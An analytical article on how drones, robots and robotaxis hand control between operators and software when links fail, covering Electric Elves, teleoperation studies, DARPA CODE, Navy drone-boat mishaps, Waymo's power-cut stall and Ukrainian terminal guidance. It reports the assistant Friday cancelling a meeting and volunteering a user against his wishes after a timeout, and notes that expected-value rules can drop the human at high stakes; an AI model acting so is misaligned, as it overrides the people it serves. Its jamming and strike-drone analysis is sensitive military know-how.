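A neighbouring country may not detect the drone. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and the authorities do not know when the drone they found wrecked on 24 August arrived. Herem estimated that keeping Estonia's anti-drone defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people, which he considered unreasonable in peacetime.

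### Why the link and the navigation fail together

A return-home routine is a backup for the link, and a backup is most valuable when it fails independently. If a drone loses its link on 1 flight in 100 and its satellite navigation on 1 in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, both happen on the same flight only once in 10,000. But if jamming causes half of the link losses and always blocks navigation as well, both fail on 1 flight in 200, which is 50 times as often. These numbers are invented, but they show how a routine with an excellent peacetime record can perform poorly in a war.

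The link and the navigation receiver are likely to fail together, because both depend on radio and an enemy defending a port has reason to attack both. A power failure on board can also disable both at once.

Losing the link also makes a navigation fault more dangerous. While the video is working, an operator may notice that the coastline in the picture does not match the map. Without the link, nobody makes that comparison and the aircraft depends entirely on its navigation, so a spoofed drone may fly its return route normally but end up in the wrong place.

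Inertial navigation works out position from the aircraft's own measured movements, so it doesn't need radio signals, but its errors grow over time. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½at² after time t. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of gravity, makes the position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by about 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift much more slowly but cost more. Matching camera pictures to a stored map can correct the drift if the ground is visible and has recognisable features.

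Holding needs less navigation than returning, but a drone circling without a known position still drifts with the wind. At 10 metres a second, the wind would move it 6 kilometres in ten minutes, which could carry it over a border. Landing or crashing at once depends least on navigation and may be the safest choice over a test range. Over a city, however, it could kill someone, and over enemy territory it could let the people who jammed the aircraft capture it.

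## Software that decides whether the human or the machine is in control

A fixed lost-link timer is crude because it triggers the fallback after a set time, regardless of how likely the operator is to return or how dangerous the fallback is. Since about 2000, researchers have been writing software that accounts for both. Some of this software also returns control to the person when the machine is performing poorly.

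### Office assistants that got no answer

Some of the most useful work on this problem came from Electric Elves, a team of software assistants used in an office at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Ten researchers there used it heavily between June and December 2000. Each had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch, volunteer its user to give a talk and post the user's location on a web page.

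*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first appeared in 2002) describes Friday, a software assistant whose hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday but might not reply, and colleagues could be waiting in the meeting room. The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices when to act alone and when to ask, but once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer.

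The researchers then limited the wait for a user's reply to five minutes, after which Friday, the software assistant, acted alone. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another volunteered Tambe as a speaker when he was unwilling. A third correctly followed a rule it had learned and postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The time limit stopped Friday from waiting indefinitely, but it returned the decision to software that had asked for help because it was likely to decide wrongly.

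The replacement was a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps for passing a decision back and forth. In the researchers' notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step that gives the user longer to reply, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, though this annoys the other attendees. A drone that circles after losing its link similarly gains time but uses fuel.

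Friday chose among strategies with a Markov decision process, a method that assigns probabilities and penalties to the possible situations and finds the best action in each. The version for meetings had 2,800 situations. Friday needed to be flexible because users took about five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device and two days when asked whether to give a talk. In the researchers' model of a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first and taking the decision back later scored 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting at once and −277 for waiting forever. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no better than acting at once.

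The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and for most users Friday made at least half of the postponements on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the users belonged to the research group that built the system and there was no comparison group. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later retrospective, draws lessons about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

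### When to stop waiting

The model behind Electric Elves leads to a rule for how long a machine should wait for a human's decision. Let Qh be the value of the human's decision, Qa the value of the machine's fallback, and w the value lost with each second of delay. Let h(t) be the chance per second that an answer arrives at time t, given that none has arrived before then.

If the machine waits until time T and then acts alone, the expected value is

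V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t)(Qh − wt) dt + S(T)(Qa − wT)

where f(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t and S(T) is the probability of no answer by time T. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the other term covers the cases in which the machine has to act. Differentiating with respect to T gives

dV/dT = f(T)(Qh − Qa) − wS(T)

Waiting a little longer pays as long as this is positive. Since h(T) = f(T)/S(T), dividing by S(T) gives the rule: keep waiting while

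h(T) × (Qh − Qa) > w

The left side is what another second of waiting is expected to gain, and the right side is what it costs.

If h never changes, the best choice doesn't either, so the machine should either act at once or wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues proved a result of this kind for cases where the harm from waiting does not accelerate. Friday still needed to take decisions back because the harm did accelerate as people sat in the meeting room. On a radio link, the machine has another reason to stop waiting, because silence makes it more likely that the link is dead.

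Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the probability that the link is alive is 0.8 at the start. If it is alive, answers arrive at a rate of 0.2 per second, or after five seconds on average. If it is dead, none will come. Let Qh − Qa be 10 and w be 1. After t seconds of silence, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the link is alive as

0.8e^(−0.2t) / (0.8e^(−0.2t) + 0.2)

Multiplying this by 0.2 gives h, and multiplying again by 10 gives the expected gain from another second of waiting.

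| Seconds of silence | Probability that the link is alive | Expected gain per second | Cost per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1 |

After about 6.9 seconds, waiting longer for the operator to answer does more harm than good. By then the operator has answered in 60 per cent of cases. The machine acts alone in the other 40 per cent, and in half of those the link was working but the operator needed more time. Even the best time limit will therefore sometimes cut off an operator who was about to reply.

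If the probability that the link is alive starts below 0.5, waiting is never worthwhile and the fallback begins at once. A jammer can therefore trigger the fallback by making the link look dead, as Iran claimed to have done to the RQ-170. The rule also needs an accurate value for the fallback, Qa, which jamming may lower by blocking satellite navigation too. If this widens the gap between Qh and Qa from 10 to 20, the machine should wait about 12.4 seconds instead of 6.9. A designer who estimates Qa from peacetime flights will make the drone switch to its fallback too early.

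An expected-value calculation can also remove the human when the stakes are high. As Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty for keeping coworkers waiting, Friday at first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. At the highest penalties it acted alone, even though its decisions were poor, because the risk of a slow reply was too great. That is reasonable for managing meetings, but in a weapon the same approach could let urgency alone justify leaving the person out. Such a formula cannot settle whether a weapon may act at all when no answer comes.

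Electric Elves partly remedied this by letting users forbid particular actions in particular situations, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. These constraints applied even when the software's calculation favoured the forbidden action. The software also avoided earlier steps that might leave it with no permitted option. Ten constraints, pooled from all the users, ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations in one version of the planner.

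Simple timers also have advantages. When the group used Electric Elves to choose speakers for research meetings, the stakes and response patterns hardly varied, so the researchers replaced the whole planner with three lines of code that waited for a person and then decided. In a replay of old records, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times. A fixed timer is also easier for an operator to predict, which matters because a handover that depends on many hidden quantities is likely to cause mode confusion. A planner is worth the extra complexity only where the link, the task or the harm from delay changes a lot from one decision to the next.

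### Choosing a controller from the state of the link

In October 2026, Zhang, Liu and Li described in *TEAR* a router for a robot arm whose remote operator has an unreliable connection. The arm can also run on its own, using an onboard model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The router runs on the robot, so it keeps working when the link fails.

The software measures delay, jitter and data loss on the command link, and uses a vision model to rate the camera image for progress, lack of movement, contact between gripper and target, and signs of trouble. A small neural network takes the recent history of these inputs, along with the arm's position and who is in control, and estimates whether a handover will soon be needed. The network was trained on recordings of an expert switching control by hand. A score of 0.40 or more triggers a handover. Another can happen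 only after the score falls below 0.30 and a short pause passes, which stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

The task was to put oranges on a plate in simulation, or toy ducks on a plate with a real arm. Every eight seconds, software switched the command link among three quality levels, the worst of which lost every command. Each method had ten attempts in each setting.

| Who controls the arm | Success, simulated / real | Mean time when successful (seconds) | Share of steps under the operator |
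|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 90% / 100% | 15.3 / 28.3 | 100% |
| Onboard model only | 60% / 50% | 33.4 / 59.5 | 0% |
| TEAR | 90% / 90% | 45.2 / 63.7 | 19.8% / 27.4% |

TEAR cut the operator's share of the work by about three-quarters with little or no loss of success, but it was slower than either controller alone. With only ten attempts, a 90 per cent success rate could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. During the real trials, the router switched control 18 times and a supervisor switched it manually four times.

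Operators working alone over a link that sometimes lost every command still succeeded in all ten real attempts, because the arm holds its last position when commands stop arriving. Waiting was safe, as it was with the surgical guidewire. The experiment shows that routing can save an operator's effort, but it does not show that routing can rescue a machine that has to keep moving.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the router's predictions on ten simulated recordings in which the expert had switched seven times. The router predicted six handovers, and two matched the expert's under a strict test that required them to fall within five samples, or about a twelfth of a second. A fixed set of rules matched three of the seven but made 28 predictions, so the router was better at avoiding unnecessary handovers, though it missed most of the necessary ones.

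*Prompt2Auto* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system, built at the Technical University of Munich, in which the robot takes over only when the connection fails. An operator used a remote console to draw a treble clef on a whiteboard, and the software learned the shape from that one example. The operator then began a second treble clef beside the first, at a different size and angle. The researchers cut the network partway through, and the robot finished the drawing.

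The fallback is unusually valuable here because the software has already seen the whole task, so under the waiting rule there is little reason to wait. The researchers present the drawing as a simplified stand-in for remote surgery, which is a large step because a whiteboard does not bleed or move. They acknowledge that their method has difficulty with tasks that involve a lot of contact. The stopping rule is also a concern. As the formula is written, the robot stops only when its uncertainty is high and it is near the end point of the original drawing, so uncertainty halfway through would not stop it. The researchers suggest using uncertainty to restrict the robot's actions in practice, which seems essential for anything riskier than drawing.

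### Blending control instead of switching it

A handover need not be all or nothing. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of combining a person's joystick commands with the output of an onboard model:

a = α × (machine's command) + (1 − α) × (person's command)

When the person does nothing, α, the weight given to the machine's command, is 1 and the machine has full control. Any joystick movement sets α to 0 in the takeover method and to 0.5 in fixed blending. In the third method, α depends on the angle θ between the person's command and the machine's, with α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)). If the two commands point in the same direction, the machine's gets almost all the weight, which does no harm because they match. If they point in opposite directions, the person's command gets almost all the weight. At right angles, each gets half.

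Fourteen people used the methods in simulation and thirteen used them with a real robot arm, on tasks such as stacking cups. They rated their workload from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning less effort.

| Method | Success, simulated / real | Workload, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 8.3% / 8.3% | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% / 34.5% | 49.0 / 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% / 77.4% | 32.2 / 36.2 |
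| Fixed blending | 44.0% / 64.3% | 53.1 / 38.5 |
| Blending by agreement | 75.0% / 67.2% | 31.1 / 41.2 |

Combining human and machine control usually worked better than either alone, even though the machine was nearly useless by itself. Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm, but blending by agreement had the highest in simulation. Fixed blending did no better than the person alone in simulation, probably because one task required sustained movement against the machine's command, and averaging opposite commands largely cancels them out.

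An experienced user with quadriplegia did at least as well overall with shared control as without it, but he preferred to steer alone. On the real arm, he also found steering alone less work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that his unusual skill may explain this. He is only one user, but military pilots are also highly trained and may resent a machine that keeps adjusting their commands.

None of this work tested a poor link, as commands reached the real arm in around 15 milliseconds. With a half-second delay, the software would compare the machine's current command with a human command based on an old picture, so the delay would cause some of the disagreement between them. Takeover avoids the averaging problem, but a late command still takes effect in full.

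*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that travels along city pavements and that the operator does not have to steer. When the robot needs help, the operator can type an instruction, sketch a path on the camera picture or draw an arrow showing direction and speed. The robot works out the detailed movements and avoids obstacles itself.

The researchers compared this with ordinary takeover by replaying recorded video and giving the robot misleading targets. The share of frames under human control fell from about 19 per cent to 10 per cent (from 0.96 to 0.498 frames per second, at five frames a second). No operator took part. A separate program judged when the robot needed help, and the researchers assumed each intervention lasted two seconds, so the result does not include the time a real person would need to understand the scene.

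A pilot study covered 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. People controlled the robot for 1.73 per cent of the time, compared with 9.74 per cent for the best of three alternatives. The reported rate of emergency interventions was 16.99 per 100 metres, or about one every six metres, which is hard to reconcile with so little time under human control unless each intervention was extremely brief. The rate also suggests that somebody still had to watch the robot closely.

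Sending the robot instructions works better over a bad link than steering it directly, because a sketched path is a small message that can remain useful for several seconds, while a joystick command is soon out of date. Researchers working on remotely controlled arms had reached much the same conclusion by 1967. But the robot has to interpret the instruction correctly without the operator correcting each movement.

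### Aircraft that continue the mission together

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the most ambitious public tests of this kind of software in aircraft. *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes CODE, a programme to add software to existing drones so that they could cope with limited bandwidth and disrupted communications. In early flights at China Lake, California, the software controlled the aircraft's direction, altitude, speed and sensors, according to DARPA (2018).

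Later in 2018 the programme moved to Yuma, Arizona, for three weeks of tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA Demonstrates UAS Autonomy and Collaboration* (2018) reports that communications and satellite navigation were unavailable for extended periods. The aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and pursued their objectives without live human direction. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) adds that the aircraft shared information and divided the objectives among themselves.

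In the final demonstration in February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft. The team ran the exercise four times, activating simulated targets and threats. DARPA (2019) says the drones achieved their objectives even with communications down and no satellite navigation. Ball (2019) reports in *DARPA Successfully Tests UAV Swarming Technologies* that the agency then prepared to pass the software to the US Navy's aviation command.

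These tests matter because they removed the link and the navigation signal together, a combination that defeats an ordinary return-home routine. Four successful runs are far too few to estimate how often the software would fail. Even if it never failed in 20 runs, a true failure rate of 10 per cent would still be plausible. DARPA was also reporting on its own programme, using a test range where the team chose the threats.

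A drone on a lost-link routine flies home along a route the operator knows. Drones running CODE can instead reassign objectives among themselves after losing contact, so one may be somewhere the operator did not foresee, doing a task that another aircraft had when the link went down.

### When the link comes back

When the link returns, the operator still has to catch up on what happened during the outage. The machine has been moving and may have changed its plan, while the last picture on the operator's screen may be minutes old. The operator may also have information that the machine lacks, for example that friendly troops have moved or that a country has closed its airspace. The machine may have better data about its immediate surroundings, unless someone has spoofed its navigation. It is therefore unsafe to assume that either the operator's information or the machine's is correct.

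Researchers have tested handovers from the operator to the machine much more thoroughly than handovers back. *Prompt2Auto* reports no trial in which the operator resumed control after the network recovered. TEAR switches control in both directions, but its tests degraded only the command link and not the video, so the operator could see what the arm was doing throughout. TEAR also reports that the expert's handovers to the machine followed clear rises in delay, jitter and data loss, but none of the visual cues showed a statistically significant change before handovers back to the person. Software can detect a failed link more easily than it can tell when a person should resume control.

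TEAR's design makes this more serious because the same score triggers a handover in either direction, giving control to whichever of the human or the machine does not have it. Zhang and colleagues describe no separate check that the link is working or that the operator is ready. A false alarm during an outage could therefore give control to an operator whose commands cannot reach the machine. The arm would stop, but an aircraft would need a better fallback.

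Old commands are another danger. The Fire Scout helicopter abandoned its lost-link routine, apparently after a single command. TEAR's physical robot arm treats a command as stale after half a second, and AURA limits how long each instruction can guide the robot. Ma and colleagues have some evidence that expiry matters. When they removed the part of their software that interprets what an instruction means in the scene, instructions four seconds old produced worse predictions than no instruction.

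Blending human and machine commands may ease the return of control, but it works poorly when the operator and the software have different estimates of the machine's position. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if the software steers left around an obstacle while the operator steers right, the combined command can drive the machine into it. Such conflicts are most likely just after an outage, when the operator's picture of the situation is least reliable.

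It would be safer for the machine to keep control at first, discard any command sent before or during the outage, and send a short summary of where it is, what it has done and what it will do next. The station would then check that its levers and settings match the machine's, which the Nogales console did not do, and the operator would confirm before taking over. These steps take time, so an operator who can see a collision coming should be able to override the machine without reading the summary first.

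A jammed link may also fail again before the operator can resume control. Participants in the drone experiment by Gundappa and colleagues needed about 13 seconds from the first alert to a decision. Suppose, as another invented example, that the link returns for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment. The chance that it lasts 13 seconds is e^(−13/30), or about 65 per cent. If it returns for only eight seconds on average, the chance falls to about 20 per cent, and most attempts to resume control would be cut off before the operator reached a decision. It then makes more sense to use each brief contact to send one clear instruction, such as a new route home, and leave the steering to the machine.

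## Drone boats and robotaxis that depended on remote help

During a brief contact, an operator can send one clear instruction only if he or she is free at that moment. Operators of fleets are less likely to be free, because many vehicles may share one network and a small team. Problems with this arrangement appeared in 2025 during the US Navy's drone-boat tests off California and during a power cut in San Francisco that stopped many of Waymo's driverless taxis.

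### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy wants fleets of small boats that can move in swarms without human command, partly to hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. At least six problems in its 2025 tests have become public:

| 2025 | Event | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| April | Boats and flying drones struggled to stay connected | Too much data for the Starlink satellite service, plus radio and network faults |
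| May | Boats rejected commands and idled | Software fault |
| 23 June | A boat under tow started its engine and capsized the support boat | "Inadvertent command" of undisclosed origin |
| July | A moving boat hit a stalled one | Software failures and human error |
| Weeks before the August outage | Starlink connection came and went during another series of tests | Not immediately clear |
| August | Two dozen boats lost contact for almost an hour | Worldwide Starlink outage |

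In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, describes how the boats idled and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them ashore. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, although stopping is usually a sensible response to a command the software cannot accept.

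In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected the software configuration. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. The company added that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. That is a fair defence of testing, but it does not address the sailors' complaint about the company's advice.

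The July collision began when one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix its software, another boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried in Dawn, cites one anonymous person with direct knowledge who attributed this collision and the June capsizing to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and the boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

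The Navy did give a cause for the June accident. A support boat was towing the drone boat out of a harbour when the drone boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to the Navy's statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The support boat's captain went into the water and was rescued. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault produced the command. In either case, software that ignored engine commands during a tow would probably have prevented the accident, much as a check on the levers would have at Nogales.

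### One satellite service for every boat

None of these accounts attributes the idled boats, the capsizing or the collision to Starlink. Starlink's part in the other problems emerged later, when Reuters reviewed internal Navy documents for *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a story carried by Marine Link.

In April, controlling several boats and aircraft at once used more data than the connection could reliably carry. Navy officials wrote that reliance on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". They also found problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. A shared link can deteriorate quickly near its limit, as the video did in the surgical guidewire test.

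The August outage affected millions of Starlink users worldwide, so the number of boats did not cause it. The boats all stopped together because they all used Starlink. A second Starlink terminal on each boat would not have helped, but a connection through another provider might have, if it could carry enough data.

The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems", while the Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, argued that Starlink's low cost and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage. He is probably right about tests, but in a war, boats meant to operate without human command would need to do more than drift for an hour during an outage.

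### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but remote staff answer questions when the software is uncertain. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the reply.

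According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The following timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, except for the last entry, which comes from the city's records.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals detected; cars cope without notable trouble |
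| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | City receives the most reports of problems with the cars |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help to proceed. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported at least 63 manual retrievals. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it confused stops with cars.

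Waymo argues that ordinary congestion caused some of the 1,593 stops and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. Both points are reasonable, but at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how serious the stops were from their number alone.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation, and one city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls,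 mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agencies cautioned that their records undercount such incidents and cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks and treated the incident as an example of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. Some cars may have lost contact, but Waymo's account describes requests that arrived and then waited for an answer, which better supports the explanation that the team was overloaded.

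Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The slow answers fit that view, but the rule that made each car wait was part of the system's design. The first version of the office assistant Friday behaved similarly, waiting indefinitely after asking its user a question. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

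During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had already called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published its staffing or request rates, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a remote team can clear 10 requests a minute and normally receives 5. If a power cut raises this to 15, the backlog grows by 5 requests a minute and reaches 50 after ten minutes. The next car to request help then waits five minutes, even though the staff handle each request as quickly as before.

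If requests arrive at a rate λ and the team clears them at a lower rate μ, the backlog after time t is (λ − μ)t and a new request waits (λ − μ)t/μ. The backlog also outlasts the surge. For example, if a team that clears 10 requests a minute has a backlog of 50 when new requests drop to 8 a minute, it needs another 25 minutes to catch up.

A team like this might look well staffed on an ordinary day. If 800 cars each ask for help once every 160 minutes, the team receives an average of 5 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, 15 or more requests would arrive in the same minute about once in 4,400 minutes, or roughly every three days. Ten such minutes in a row would practically never happen. But in a power cut, many cars meet the same problem at the same time. They would overwhelm the team if each asked just three times as often, once every 53 minutes.

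Slow answers can also generate more requests, because a car stuck behind a waiting car may soon need help too. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis in images from that night were blocking others. Staff may have to free the cars in front first, because helping a car in the middle of a jam achieves nothing if the one ahead cannot move. A system that treats each car separately makes this difficult.

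### Why a safe stop can become a hazard

When one car's software can't handle a situation, stopping is often the safest choice, since other drivers can usually get around the car. But when a whole fleet follows the same rule, many cars can stop at once and block emergency vehicles. Suppose an ambulance has to cross 20 junctions, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being blocked by a stopped car. The ambulance has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting at least one blockage. If the chance at each junction rises to 2 per cent, the ambulance's chance of meeting a blockage rises to about 33 per cent, and the detours are more likely to be blocked as well.

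Recovery also gets harder when dozens of cars stall at once, because it takes many crews, who have to drive through the traffic the cars are blocking. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its emergency hotline. As a result, dispatchers had trouble reporting blocked vehicles when there were the most to report. A safety test of one car would not have revealed these problems, and the city agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet.

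### Changes and similar events in 2026

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. Cars in that situation "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the hearing, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company also described more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

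Reducing requests makes more sense than permanently employing enough people for a rare emergency. If the new instructions removed two-thirds of the 15 requests a minute in the example, the team would return to its normal load. But the instructions only cover dark traffic signals, and an earthquake would raise other questions, such as whether a damaged road is passable. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests it could now handle.

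State regulators have not made this a condition of Waymo's expansion. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that its staff asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions and approved an expanded service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut in San Francisco. Staff ruled that the objection was outside their review, which covered passenger safety plans, and that road safety was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. They therefore approved the expansion without ruling on what went wrong in December.

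On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours. Waymo blamed congestion.

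Heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing the service. Having fewer cars on the road limits both requests for remote help and obstruction of traffic, but Waymo could reduce its fleet in advance only because the storm was forecast. Neither event tested the changes Waymo made for power cuts.

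### What would be different under jamming

Nobody attacked the links in California, so these cases are evidence about overload and shared failures rather than jamming itself. But jamming could cause the same kind of overload. A jammer can disrupt every vehicle in an area at once, so a team staffed for occasional, unrelated problems could fall behind within minutes. If a fleet relies on one network, an enemy could also disrupt the whole fleet by attacking that network.

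In San Francisco, requests reached the staff and waited, but jamming could stop requests from arriving, so operators would see none when the vehicles most needed help. The requests would all arrive together when the link returned. If two dozen boats each needed two minutes of attention from one of four operators, the last boats would wait ten minutes, and the enemy might have jammed the link again by then.

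Waymo's main remedy would also be unreliable under jamming, because the company has to tell each car that a region has lost power. A jammed vehicle might never receive that message and would have to recognise the situation from its own sensors. Recovery crews could reach the stopped taxis on foot and tow the Navy's boats to shore, but doing so under fire would be far more dangerous. Most aircraft cannot stop and wait for help as the taxis did.

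Of these events, the Starlink outage in August was the most like jamming, because the boats lost contact completely. But the boats were off a friendly coast, and the outage ended within about an hour, with no enemy trying to prolong it.

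## Strike drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without the operator

Many of the small explosive drones in the war in Ukraine have onboard software that steers them the rest of the way to the target if the link to the operator fails late in an attack. Engineers call this terminal guidance. The US Navy's test boats, by contrast, stopped and waited when they lost their Starlink connection.

Jamming made drones that could finish an attack without the operator attractive to both sides. Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, described interference so dense that countless drones fell before reaching their targets. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told them about a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said his unit "simply could not hit it" without the guidance software.

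### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The most detailed public description is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Most of the drones it covers are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera.

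The pilot flies the drone to the area manually and looks for a target, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen to help identify it. Once satisfied, the pilot switches on the target lock. In a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a red square appears around the vehicle and the software takes over the flying. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another controls the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. With a similar system, VGI-9, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts, for example to aim at a thinner part of a tank's armour.

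Drones often lose the link to their operator before they reach the target. Jammers tend to protect a particular vehicle or position, so interference is worst during the final approach, and hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Ukraine's own jamming also interferes with its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time.

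Some drones are likely to lose contact with their operators during an attack even without enemy interference. The Hornet, a fixed-wing strike drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal and can lose the signal in a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this in an interview relayed by 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

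### The last chance to abort

An operator can call off the attack only while a command can still reach the drone, and must decide from a picture that is already old. If the link fails in both directions at once, the time between the last scene the operator can act on and the impact is

B = L + r + d/v

where L is the delay around the control loop, r is the operator's reaction time, d is the distance left when the link fails and v is the drone's speed.

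CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among FPV pilots' difficulties. If the delay is 2 seconds, the operator needs 1 second to react, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 300 metres from the target, then B is 2 + 1 + 12, or 15 seconds. In that time, somebody walking at a normal pace covers about 20 metres and could reach the target from outside the last usable picture. Cutting the delay to 0.3 seconds would still leave B above 13 seconds, because B depends mostly on how far the drone is from the target when it loses the link.

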